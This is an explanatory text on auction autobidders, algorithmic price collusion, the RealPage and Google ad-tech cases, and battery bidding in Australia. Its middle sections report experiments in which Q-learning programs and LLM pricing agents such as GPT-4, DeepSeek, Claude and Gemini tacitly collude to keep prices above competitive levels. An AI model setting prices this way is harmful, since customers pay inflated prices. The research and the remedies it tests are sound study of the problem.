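An advertiser can still gain by misstating what it wants to its autobidder. In the three-slot example, the hotel's true limit is £50 per booking, and the autobidder pays £2.90 for slots worth £3, a surplus of 10p. If the hotel states a limit of £35, the autobidder values each slot at 70p and buys only the first two, for £1.30. Those two slots are worth £2 to the hotel, so its surplus rises to 70p.

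*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) studies what happens when all advertisers choose their bidding instructions strategically. If they can set budgets, an equilibrium without random choices achieves at least half of the best possible total. If they can state only a value per click or a target return, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of advertisers. Letting advertisers set a budget may therefore matter as much as the bidding method.

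There are at least two possible reasons why a profit-seeking firm would use software that buys slots at a loss. One explanation in the 2024 survey is that managers give their marketing staff a simple target because the staff's interests differ slightly from their own, much as owners give managers targets. Perlroth and Mehta offer another, based on trust in the platform. If a platform can raise its minimum prices after seeing the bids, a detailed bid reveals how much more the advertiser would pay. In their model, the advertiser does better by stating an average target instead.

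### When the seller also supplies the bidder

An advertiser can buy an autobidder from an independent company, but platforms also offer their own. If a hotel uses Google's autobidder, Google can predict the value of a slot, choose the hotel's bid and run the auction that sets the price. The hotel wants cheap bookings, while Google earns more when the hotel spends more. The 2024 survey notes that when autobidders spend up to their limits, the platform's revenue equals the total stated value of what they win. The platform then has a reason to put each slot to its best use, but when an autobidder buys a slot for less than the advertiser's stated limit, it spends the saving on more slots.

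Google argues that its software can set a precise bid for every auction, using information about the user that an advertiser bidding by hand couldn't process in time. It says this brings more sales at a similar or lower cost. It cites the travel company loveholidays, which earned 57 per cent more profit with Google's bidder than with the company's own, though Google chose the example. Google also reports 19 per cent more sales and sign-ups for campaigns that let its software lower their target return while it looks for new customers. A lower target lets the software spend more on each sale, so the figure doesn't show whether these advertisers made more profit.

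Critics doubt that a company with so many roles will run the auction fairly. In April 2025 an American judge, Leonie Brinkema, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised two markets for display advertising on websites: the software publishers use to sell their slots, and the exchange where the auctions take place. The court found that Google had manipulated auctions in its own favour, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026). Under one policy, called Last Look, Google's exchange received the best rival bid before making its own. If the rival had offered 80p, a buyer on Google's exchange who was willing to pay £1 could win with 81p.

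The ruling didn't concern autobidders, and the judge rejected a separate claim that Google had monopolised the networks through which advertisers buy. The ruling is evidence that a platform with several roles in an auction may abuse them, but not that Google's autobidders have overcharged anyone.

In September 2026 Judge Brinkema refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its ad exchange and ordered rules of conduct instead (National Law Review, *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*). The rules ban Last Look and require Google to give publishers a record, for each advertisement, of the competing prices, any adjustments and why the winner won. They will last six years, and a monitor will have access to Google's source code. Digiday's *Google’s ad tech remedies decoded* reports that the rules also restrict how Google's ad-buying business behaves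 in the auctions. The privacy expert Alan Chapell told Digiday that Google could comply with bans on its old tactics while inventing new ones. Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expects Google's dominance to continue.

Amazon also runs auctions for search advertisements. Marketing Brew's *Google won’t have to sell off ad exchange in ad-tech monopoly case* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in the same week as Brinkema's order, alleging that it had secretly inflated prices in these auctions. Amazon strongly disagrees, and no court has yet ruled on the claim.

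## AI pricing agents in simulated markets

In simulated auctions and share markets, pairs of Q-learning programs earned extra profit by competing less aggressively, without being told to. Two shops that let such programs set their prices could end up overcharging customers in the same way. Researchers have looked for this effect in simulated shops, where they can calculate the competitive price exactly and replay any week with one thing changed. Prices often end up above the competitive level, but changing the rival, instructions or data feed can bring them most of the way back down.

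### When a high price can last

Suppose *n* shops sell identical coffee and every customer goes to the cheapest. If all of them charge the price a monopolist would choose, they share its weekly profit *M* equally and each earns *M*/*n*. The discount factor δ is the value today of £1 of profit next week. It is below 1 because of interest, and because the shop might close before next week. Charging the high price for ever is then worth

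(*M*/*n*)(1 + δ + δ² + …) = *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)).

A shop that undercuts the others by a penny takes almost all of *M* this week. If the others respond by selling at cost from then on, a threat that economists call a grim trigger, the shop earns nothing afterwards. Undercutting therefore doesn't pay as long as *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)) is at least *M*, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. It rises because each seller's share of the collusive profit shrinks, while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

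Whether the shops can hold the price also depends on how quickly they notice a cut. If the other shops take *k* weeks to notice, the undercutter earns *M* in each of those weeks, and the condition becomes δ*ᵏ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*. With δ = 0.9, five shops can hold the price if they notice within two weeks (0.9² = 0.81) but not if they need three (0.9³ = 0.73). Software that checks rivals' prices every hour shortens that delay.

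When products differ, a firm that undercuts its rivals wins only some of their customers, and every firm still makes some profit in a price war. In the two coffee shops' original table, undercutting raises a shop's weekly profit from 60 to 70, and the rival's response then keeps it at 40. The threshold is (70 − 60)/(70 − 40), or one third.

*M* cancels out of the condition for identical goods, so the same δ that sustains the monopoly price also sustains every price between it and cost. This is a simple case of the folk theorem, by which sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes in a repeated game. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the theorem an existence theory, not a selection theory. Researchers can't use it to predict which of these prices two particular programs will reach, so they have to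 run the programs to find out.

### Programs that learn to punish

Most later experiments follow the design of *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which studied Q-learning. Two programs sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. Customers choose one of the products or buy nothing, and a small price difference makes only some of them switch. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92.

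Each program chooses from 15 prices, based only on the two prices from the previous period. It learns a score for each price in each of the 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, or 3,375 scores in total, in the same way as the simulated share traders. The programs have no information about demand and can't communicate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the maximum. In their main experiment, it averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average ranged from 70 to 90 per cent.

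To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both had settled at 1.78, the other program then cut its own price by about 13 per cent, to roughly 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. After a small forced cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period, which they wouldn't have done if prices were merely drifting back to their earlier level.

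The programs also priced more competitively when punishment couldn't work. With a grim trigger, collusion in this market requires a discount factor (δ) above about 0.4 with two sellers and about 0.56 with four. The main experiment used δ = 0.95. Lowering it to 0.35 cut the profit gain to 16 per cent, and most of that could come from having only 15 prices to choose from. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned little extra. Adding sellers weakened collusion but didn't end it, with a gain of 64 per cent for three sellers and 56 per cent for four. The gain also fell below 60 per cent when a seller entered and left the market at random.

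Critics often say the programs learn far too slowly for real shops. With mid-range settings, they took 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years if they set a price every five minutes, though they began to raise prices well before that. Training in a simulator would help only partly, because much of what a program learns applies only to the rival it trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent. The programs then regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

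### High prices from bad learning

Another objection is that some programs charge high prices only because they never found out that a lower price would earn more. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that this can happen. Suppose both coffee shops' programs start with a score of zero for every price, and by chance both charge £8 whenever they experiment. The score for £8 rises, while £7 stays at zero because neither program has tried it. When experimentation stops, both charge £8 for good, though either shop would earn 70 instead of 60 in the first week after cutting its price to £7.

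The same accident can fix the price at £7. The proof also relies on every seller happening to charge the same price throughout the experimental phase, which is unlikely. It shows that the chance of lock-in is above zero, but not that lock-in is common.

Economists call collusion between pricing programs spurious if the programs have failed to find a profitable price cut, and genuine if they would punish one. Most of the high prices in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment look genuine by this test, since forced cuts were rarely profitable. Customers pay too much in both cases, but spurious collusion is easier to end. A firm that cuts its price from £8 to £7 for a week will find that it earns more, unless its rival punishes the cut, in which case it will learn to go back to £8.

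### Language models as price setters

An LLM needs no training in the market. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two copies of GPT-4 into Calvano and colleagues' market in runs of 300 periods. Each period, each copy received its seller's cost, a range of sensible prices, the notes it had written the period before, and a record of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit over up to 100 past periods. It then explained its reasoning, wrote new notes and set a price. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the rival was a machine.

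The researchers compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In both, they asked the model to maximise long-run profit. In one, they added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In the other, they suggested trying risky or aggressive options and pointed out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Both versions of the prompt produced prices above the competitive level. The undercutting version led to an average price of 1.69, about halfway to the monopoly price. The profitability version led to much higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and the sellers' joint profit came close to the maximum. The fact that lower prices sell more was not new information to GPT-4, so the difference came from emphasis. A shopkeeper could write either sentence without thinking about competition law. She would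 get no warning from GPT-4, even though its replies to the researchers included an assurance that it wouldn't help a seller collude.

Fish and colleagues then searched the model's notes for the mechanism. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, nearly all as something to avoid. Since a model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, the researchers reset the runs to an early period, replaced the notes with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the model choose again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average, about a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Notes about undercutting lowered it by 0.038.

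The evidence that sellers actually punish price cuts is weaker than it was for Q-learning. With the profitability version, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 in the next period, and with the undercutting version the response was a fifth as large. These are averages over ordinary play, so the response to a sudden large cut may be stronger. But they are consistent with a market in which sellers keep prices up partly to avoid price wars, which rarely happen.

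In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profitability version, and again found profits well above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79. Profits were lower than GPT-4's, at about 43 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the maximum.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reran the experiment with the same instructions on DeepSeek-V3.1 and reproduced only some of the results. The profitability version again led to higher prices than the undercutting version, and 76 per cent of its runs ended above the competitive level. But the undercutting version produced an average price below that level, whereas both versions had led to overcharging in the original experiment.

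LLM sellers can also divide a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026) aims to replicate an experiment in which two LLM firms chose how much of two products to make. The firms came to specialise in different products without exchanging messages. This probably lowered costs, since each firm withdrew from the product its rival could make more cheaply, but it left customers with less choice of seller.

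### Sellers that differ

Competing shops are unlikely to run the same model with the same instructions and data. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how pricing agents behave when these differ. They used DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model, and varied its patience by telling it how far ahead to maximise profit. They also varied how much of its rival's price history it could see.

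| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient LLMs | 22% |
| Two short-sighted LLMs | about 0% |
| One patient and one short-sighted LLM | 10% |
| One LLM with more price data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller LLM, both patient | 21% |
| A patient LLM and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient LLM and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
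| Three patient LLMs | 36% |
| Four patient LLMs | 11% |
| Five patient LLMs | 3% |

The discount-factor condition helps to explain several of these results. Every seller must meet it, so one impatient seller can break the arrangement. If one coffee shop has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.2, the second is below the threshold of one third and will undercut the first. Data matter because a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't tell whether its sales fell because the rival cut prices or because the week was quiet, so it can't reliably punish price cuts.

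Fish and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4 less patient by telling it that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price only fell from 1.69 to 1.68. This needn't contradict Keppo and colleagues' result. A mild preference for early profit corresponds to a discount factor slightly below 1, which is still far above the threshold for two sellers, whereas a very short-sighted seller's discount factor is below it.

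The jump to 36 per cent with three sellers looks odd, since theory predicts that a third seller makes collusion harder. Part of the jump may come from measuring prices against the competitive level. In Calvano and colleagues' market, adding sellers lowers the competitive price and raises the monopoly price, so full collusion would put prices 31 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers and 46 per cent above it with three. If Keppo and colleagues' market behaves similarly, their three sellers were only slightly more collusive than their two. The three sellers also took longer to settle, and five sellers never sustained collusion within the experiment.

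Using models of different sizes barely lowered prices. The larger model, with 32 billion parameters, settled on a high price, and the smaller one, with 14 billion, followed it. Competition authorities therefore can't assume that customers are protected just because sellers use different software.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies in markets with four sellers. Each model was its maker's cheapest, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79 per cent for Claude, 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Having four sellers therefore does not guarantee competition, although the four patient sellers in Keppo and colleagues' study stayed fairly close to it.

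The four GPT sellers had no profit gain, even though they weren't competing. Their prices drifted above the monopoly level, and so many customers stopped buying that profits fell. A regulator who measured collusion by profit alone would have missed the very high prices.

Mixing models made no significant difference on average, although the market with one seller of each kind was less collusive than the average single-model market. Which models were mixed mattered more than whether they were mixed. Gemini opened with the highest prices and tended to draw rivals' prices up, while Claude opened lower and cut its prices when its rivals did. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep prices from settling in any market.

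Gemini led the move to high prices but gained less from it than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few hundredths less and took more of the customers. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to only about one in five new undercuts, whereas a grim trigger strategy would have punished every one. Blame is harder to assign when the seller that raises the price may be the one that profits least.

### Same market, different set-up

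A firm that uses an LLM has to decide what information to give it and what to ask it for, and these choices can matter as much as the model. Bichler and colleagues studied these choices in a market for identical goods where the cheapest seller gets all the customers, the same setup used to derive the threshold. Most ordinary learning programs ended up pricing near cost, though some took up to ten million periods to do so. But two copies of a standard method called UCB kept their prices close to the highest allowed.

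Bichler and colleagues then ran LLMs in two main set-ups. In the first, which resembled Fish and colleagues' design, the model received the raw history of both sellers' prices and set one price each period. Two such sellers kept prices well above cost. In the second, the model received a summary of past results and assigned a probability to each possible price. The seller drew its prices from these probabilities for the next 25 or 50 periods before querying the model again. With two sellers of this kind, prices drifted towards the competitive level.

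To see how prices can drift down, suppose coffee costs £5 to supply and the rival charges £6, £7 or £8 with equal probability. A shop charging £8 makes a sale only if the rival also charges £8 and the customer chooses the shop, so it earns an average of 50p per customer. It would earn £1 at £7 and 83p at £6. £7 therefore looks best in its summary, and it stops charging £8. If both shops do this and now choose evenly between £6 and £7, charging £7 earns 50p and charging £6 earns 75p, so they cut prices again. A shop that sees raw prices may instead notice that its rival has charged £8 for ten weeks running, and keep its own price unchanged.

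The second set-up is also much cheaper to run, because it uses the model once every 25 periods instead of every period. A shop selling low-value goods might choose it for that reason alone, and its customers would benefit. But the two set-ups differ in several ways, including the data, the instructions, the form of the answer and how often the model gives one, so the comparison doesn't show which difference does most to keep prices up.

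When the researchers mixed two kinds of LLM seller, some markets never settled. One seller held a high price, and the other learned to charge just below it and take the customers. The first then briefly cut its price to win them back before returning to the high price. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost throughout, so a test for collusion based only on steady, matching prices would miss this pattern.

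### Ways to bring prices down

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to collude, but evidence that this works is mixed. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to this instruction. In Garra's experiments with DeepSeek, a warning lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Lee cites work by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which an outside enforcement mechanism reduced collusion but a written ban did not.

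Garra also tried changing the sellers' incentives by deducting expected damages from the profits of a seller that overcharged. This follows a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine doesn't change the price a cartel settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. With the deduction, the profitability instructions led to prices close to the competitive level. Another method added a seller that priced at random, which pushed prices below the competitive level for the enlarged market. The deduction is easier to apply in a simulation than in a real market, because the experimenter knows what the competitive price would have been.

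*Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* reports that LLMs coordinated without exchanging messages in repeated auctions with few bidders, but returned to competitive behaviour as the number of bidders grew.

### From simulated shops to real ones

These experiments show that separate pricing agents can keep prices high without being told to. They also identify some of the causes and show how easily the result changes. They don't measure how many real shops overcharge in this way. A figure such as 76 per cent of runs ending above the competitive level describes only the runs one researcher chose to carry out, with one model and one set of instructions. Using it to forecast what will happen in real markets would require knowing which models, instructions and data firms use. Keppo and colleagues turned to experiments partly because LLM pricing is too new for there to be much public data. The evidence from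 real markets concerns older pricing software, at petrol stations and in rental housing.

The simulated markets are also simpler than real ones. In most of them, the same few sellers compete throughout and their costs never change. Calvano and colleagues point out that when a real rival cuts its price, a seller often can't tell whether the rival is cheating or has found a cheaper supplier. Fixed formulas usually stand in for customers, though *Institutional AI* describes one simulation in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents.

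The simulations also leave out people, since machines make the decisions on all sides for hundreds of periods once a run begins. But some of the commerce agents that Bichler and colleagues describe only prepare price changes for a person to approve. That person might stop a price rise, or might approve it because profits are up.

Simulation may be more useful for examining a particular firm than for estimating how common collusion is. Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority which suspects collusion could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a copy of the firm's market. It could force a price cut and watch the response, which nobody can do with a human manager's past decisions. For an LLM, Bichler and colleagues' results imply that the authority would need to know what data the model received, how often it set a price and what kind of rival it faced, as well as the model's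 name and instructions.

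## Pricing software at German petrol stations and in American rental housing

The best evidence on pricing software in real markets comes from two cases. At German petrol stations, rivals' separate programs may have learned that price cuts are unprofitable. In American rental housing, competing landlords took rent recommendations from one company, RealPage, whose software used their private data.

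### How researchers dated the software

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public register within a minute. Websites and apps pass the prices on to drivers, and rivals' software can read them too. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) calculated the margins of 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018, subtracting taxes and the local wholesale price from the pump price. The average margin was 8.3 cents a litre, on petrol that sold for €1.36.

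The register doesn't show whether a person or a program chose the price. A trade magazine reported that machine-learning software reached German stations in the summer of 2017, but vendors don't disclose their customers. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it reacted to a rival. Their test splits a station's record in two at each possible week and keeps the split where the averages before and after fit the data best. If a station changes its price six times a day for 75 weeks and nine times a day afterwards, the test picks week 75, because any other split would mix sixes and nines in the same average.

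A station counted as an adopter only if at least two of the three pricing habits changed within four weeks of each other, since one habit can change for many reasons, such as a new manager. About a fifth of the stations, 3,323, met this test, and more than half of their adoption dates fell in the spring or summer of 2017.

Owners can set goals for this software, such as a market share or a minimum price. One vendor says that 80 to 90 per cent of owners leave the default operation unchanged. If so, most of these stations are at step 3, where a machine decides within limits.

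### What happened to margins

| Who adopted | Change in average margin (cents per litre) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A station with no rival in its postcode | +0.3 | 0.5 |
| A station with at least one rival | +0.9 | 0.2 |
| One of the two stations in a postcode | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both stations in a postcode | +3.2 | 1.2 |

The last two rows give the average margin of the two stations. Only the increases for stations with rivals and for pairs in which both stations adopted the software are statistically significant. If the software had merely forecast demand better, stations without rivals should have gained too. Where both stations adopted it, margins rose by 38 per cent and prices by 4 cents a litre, or €2 on a 50-litre tank.

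Margins rose slowly after both stations adopted the software. They were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months, 1.2 cents higher in the next six and 3.9 cents higher after that, though only the last figure is significant at the 5 per cent level. If the programs had failed to learn how to compete, margins would have started high and fallen as the programs improved.

After both stations had adopted the software, the probability that one answered the other's price cut within five minutes rose by 18 percentage points, but their response to price increases showed no such change. In markets without the software, the station that usually charged more undercut its rival on about three days a month. This practically stopped once both had adopted it. Assad and colleagues conclude that each program learned from the other's responses that undercutting is pointless, because the rival always follows.

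The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Both stations adopted in only about 100 postcodes, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.9 to 5.6 cents. The estimate has also changed, from 28 per cent in Assad and colleagues' 2020 draft to "almost 40 percent" in Clark and Ershov's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023), which summarised the version that a journal had accepted. That version used four habits instead of three, including reactions to oil prices and the weather. A talk by Ershov, MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), gave 30 per cent. The 2024 journal article by Assad and colleagues extends the result to markets with three stations, where margins again rose only if all of them adopted.

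### Doubts about the petrol study

The study relies on adoption dates that the researchers inferred from changes in stations' pricing habits. A station that looks like an adopter may instead have changed its habits because head office took over its pricing or wrote new rules by hand. Random mistakes would mostly hide an effect, by mixing adopters with non-adopters. Mistakes that depend on the rival are more worrying, because a station may react to a rival's new software by changing its own prices more often, and so look like an adopter itself. Assad and colleagues reply that in 390 of nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, only one of the two stations ever looked like an adopter. Their results also barely changed when they dropped the roughly 30 postcodes where both stations appeared to adopt in the same month.

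Adopters also had more rivals and busier locations than other stations before they adopted the software. The researchers therefore used only the variation in adoption predicted by the share of a brand's other stations that had adopted, to separate the software's effect from the station's circumstances. A station in a small town is more likely to adopt if its brand helps with the cost, and the brand is unlikely to have made that decision because of conditions in the town. When the researchers substituted the adoption rate of an unrelated brand, the effect disappeared, as expected. The main findings also held under stricter rules for dating adoption and after the removal of Shell stations, which had a price-matching guarantee.

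This method would still mislead if a head office changed its whole pricing strategy when it bought the software. Stations without rivals showed no clear gain, which is evidence against a simple brand-wide price rise, but a brand could have chosen to compete less aggressively only where it had rivals.

It is also unclear whose software the stations used. The trade magazine named a Danish firm, a2i Systems, and Harrington (2024) writes that German stations widely adopted its program. But a2i told Assad and colleagues that it had never been active in Germany. If two rivals bought from the same vendor, the petrol case would be closer to the rental one. Clark and Ershov therefore want competition authorities to take a census of petrol-pricing software.

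The Q-learning programs in the simulated shops took about a million steps to settle on high prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German stations changed their prices about once an hour. At that rate a million steps would take 114 years, but margins rose after about one year. If the stations' programs did learn to collude, they must have used faster methods or learned a great deal from past data before they started setting prices.

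### Higher prices without punishment

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers have software that responds automatically to rivals and changes prices more often than those rivals can. In their model, even simple programs of this kind can raise prices without collusion.

In the price-setting version of the delegation game, the two firms each charge £52 and earn £968 if their owners choose prices at the same moment. Suppose instead that one firm sets its price once a week, while the other uses a program that responds at once with its own most profitable price. When the slow firm charges *p*, the program charges 39 + *p*/4. The slow firm knows that raising its price will raise its rival's, so it charges £53.57 and the program charges £52.39. The slow firm then earns £972 and the fast one £1,003, and customers of both firms pay more.

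This explanation doesn't fit the petrol stations well. It predicts higher prices when only one of two rivals has the software, but Assad and colleagues found no change in that case, either in the market as a whole or at the station without it. The evidence from Amazon also points towards collusion. Lee cites work by Musolff that found repricing patterns there consistent with it.

### What RealPage's software did

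RealPage, a company based in Texas, sells software that recommends rents for flats. The Justice Department alleged that the software used private information from competing landlords to make these recommendations. Such information reveals more than advertisements do. If a landlord advertises a flat at $1,800 a month but gives the tenant one month free on a one-year lease, the rent averages $1,650 a month. Rivals see the advertised rent, but a program with the lease records can use the lower figure. The department also alleged that some of the software's features limited rent cuts or brought competitors' rents into line, and that RealPage hosted meetings where landlords exchanged sensitive information.

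A shared adviser doesn't need to learn how to punish price cuts. If the two coffee shops shared an adviser designed to maximise their total profit, it would recommend £8 to both. But either shop could earn more by ignoring the advice and charging £7, so the arrangement depends on both shops following it.

How often landlords accepted RealPage's recommendations is disputed. In 2022 Heather Vogell of the news organisation ProPublica reported that, according to former RealPage employees, landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent of them. RealPage has called such acceptance rates greatly exaggerated. The rate would be hard to interpret even if both sides agreed on it, because a recommendation can affect the rent without being accepted. If a landlord plans to charge $1,700, receives a recommendation of $1,800 and settles on $1,780, the landlord has rejected the recommendation but still charges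 $80 more because of it.

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024. They claimed that landlords had unlawfully agreed to share information and align their rents through RealPage's software, and that the company had monopolised the market for such software. RealPage replied that landlords could reject its recommendations, that the software also recommended lower rents, and that the real cause of high rents was a housing shortage. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active*.

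### Did rents rise?

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim compared American apartment buildings that used rent-setting software with others nearby, and found that those using it raised rents in booms and cut them in slumps. A landlord with good software might do this without coordinating with anyone, so a researcher who looked only at boom years could mistake better forecasting for collusion.

To tell the two apart, they tested whether rents better fitted landlords who each maximised their own profit or users of the same software who maximised their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better, and they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the increase at $70 a month in buildings that used the software, or $3.8 billion nationwide in 2023.

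RealPage disputes that its software inflates rents. Both estimates come from economic models, because nobody can observe what rents in the same buildings would have been without the software. The estimates depend heavily on how readily tenants would move to another building, which also has to be estimated. Landlords can overcharge in a tight market too, so a housing shortage doesn't settle the dispute.

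### Batteries that share a bidding program

In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) applied a similar test to large batteries in Australia's electricity market, where much better data are available. The batteries store power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Their owners set goals, such as how much risk to take, and a vendor's program submits the bids. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity whose vendor he could identify.

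Eschenbaum could alter one battery's bid, rerun the market's price calculation and see who would have gained or lost. Suppose a battery could earn an extra $400 by selling more power, but this would lower the price and cost other owners' batteries $600. An owner that cared only about its own profit would sell the extra power. An owner that gave the others' profit a weight of λ would sell it only if 400 − 600λ was above zero, which requires λ to be less than two thirds.

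In the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales that would have lost money for other firms whose batteries ran the same program. The estimate of λ was close to one, as if a dollar lost by another client counted as much as one lost by the battery's own owner. This happened only where the vendor handled more than about 30 per cent of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups, matched by number and size, from batteries that used different programs. None of them explained the bids as well as the real groups did.

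He puts the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, assuming all other bids stayed the same. That is small, though the number of batteries is growing fast. The test infers the programs' aims from their bids, so it can't show whether a vendor intended this behaviour. A regulator who looked only at ownership would have treated the batteries as independent competitors.

### The RealPage settlement

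In November 2025 the Justice Department announced a proposed settlement. It requires RealPage to:

- stop using competitors' private data when its software calculates a rent;
- train its models only on private data that are at least 12 months old, with no data from active leases;
- avoid models that estimate the effect of location for any area smaller than a state;
- remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents;
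- stop collecting sensitive information through market surveys, and stop discussing pricing strategies or trends based on private data at its meetings;
- accept a monitor appointed by the court, and help the department's case against landlords.

The settlement includes no fine and doesn't require RealPage to admit wrongdoing. A group that favours tougher enforcement criticised it, but the government told the court that the terms fully resolved its concerns (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

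The terms may be weak. RealPage can still train one model on many landlords' private records once these are a year old, and its software can still use rivals' advertised rents. A model trained on old leases could still learn that landlords earn more by leaving flats empty than by cutting rents. The ban on local estimates is more restrictive, because landlords compete with nearby buildings rather than with those across a whole state.

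The court approved the settlement in May 2026, and the approval was probably final. MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026) calls it final in the headline but preliminary in the summary. However, Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026) reported the next day that the judge had signed off on the deal, and WSOC-TV describes a final judgment of nearly 40 pages. Under the Tunney Act, which governs such settlements, the court enters a final judgment after a public comment period if it finds the terms to be in the public interest.

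The approval didn't end the states' case. RealPage argued that the federal settlement had left the states with nothing to sue over, and a group of them asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Renters had also brought class actions in Tennessee against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators. In October 2026 a judge there gave final approval to settlements worth nearly $360 million, as Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. Defendants often settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so these payments don't prove that the software raised rents.

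### Why the law fits one case better

People use "algorithmic collusion" to mean several things that the law treats differently (Fisher, 2025). The main American ban on price-fixing applies to a "contract, combination, or conspiracy". Rivals who merely watch each other's prices and respond don't break it, even if customers pay as much as they would under a cartel.

Landlords who knowingly give private data to a common adviser, expecting their competitors to do the same, come much closer to an agreement. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the vendor as the hub. Buying the same software does not by itself amount to an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing program. That case did not involve the pooling of confidential data alleged against RealPage.

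Competition law is even harder to apply to the German stations, if their programs really learned separately. Each station's owner could buy a program, let it read public prices and never contact a rival. The RealPage terms wouldn't help, because they restrict private data. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities examine the programs' pricing rules instead of searching for communication between firms. Like Calvano and colleagues, they propose testing programs in simulations, but they would do this before a firm uses the program. But a program that responds to every price cut may also be competing for customers, so the authority would have to look at the prices that result over time. Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, suggested in 2018 that if evidence of harm grew, firms might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement, and outside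 software suppliers might become liable too.

At least two American states have laws aimed at shared pricing software. New York's, which took effect in December 2025, forbids landlords to set rents with software that collects data from several owners and recommends rents to them, even if the data are public. RealPage has challenged it in court as a restriction on free speech. California's law took effect in January 2026 and covers every industry. It bans the use of a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and bans coercing anyone to adopt the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier to sue, because a plaintiff's complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out the possibility that the defendants acted independently. But the law defines a shared algorithm as one that two or more parties use, so it would not cover two petrol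 stations that each used their own program.

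## Negotiation tournaments between AI agents

Some firms already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator*, 2026). Tournaments let researchers repeat the same negotiation thousands of times with different agents. In the largest one so far, friendly agents did better overall than cold ones, mainly because they reached more deals. In another, set in a simulated freight market, LLMs usually lost to specialised programs, though the LLMs tested were not the strongest available.

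### Walking away, dividing and trading

Suppose a woman is selling a used chair and a man wants to buy it. A second-hand shop would pay her £50 for it and sell him a similar one for £80, so she will refuse anything below £50 and he will refuse to pay more than £80. These limits are their walk-away points. Any price in between leaves both better off than going to the shop. At £60, for example, she gains £10 and he gains £20. If the shop offered her £90, no price would suit both, and they would be right not to agree.

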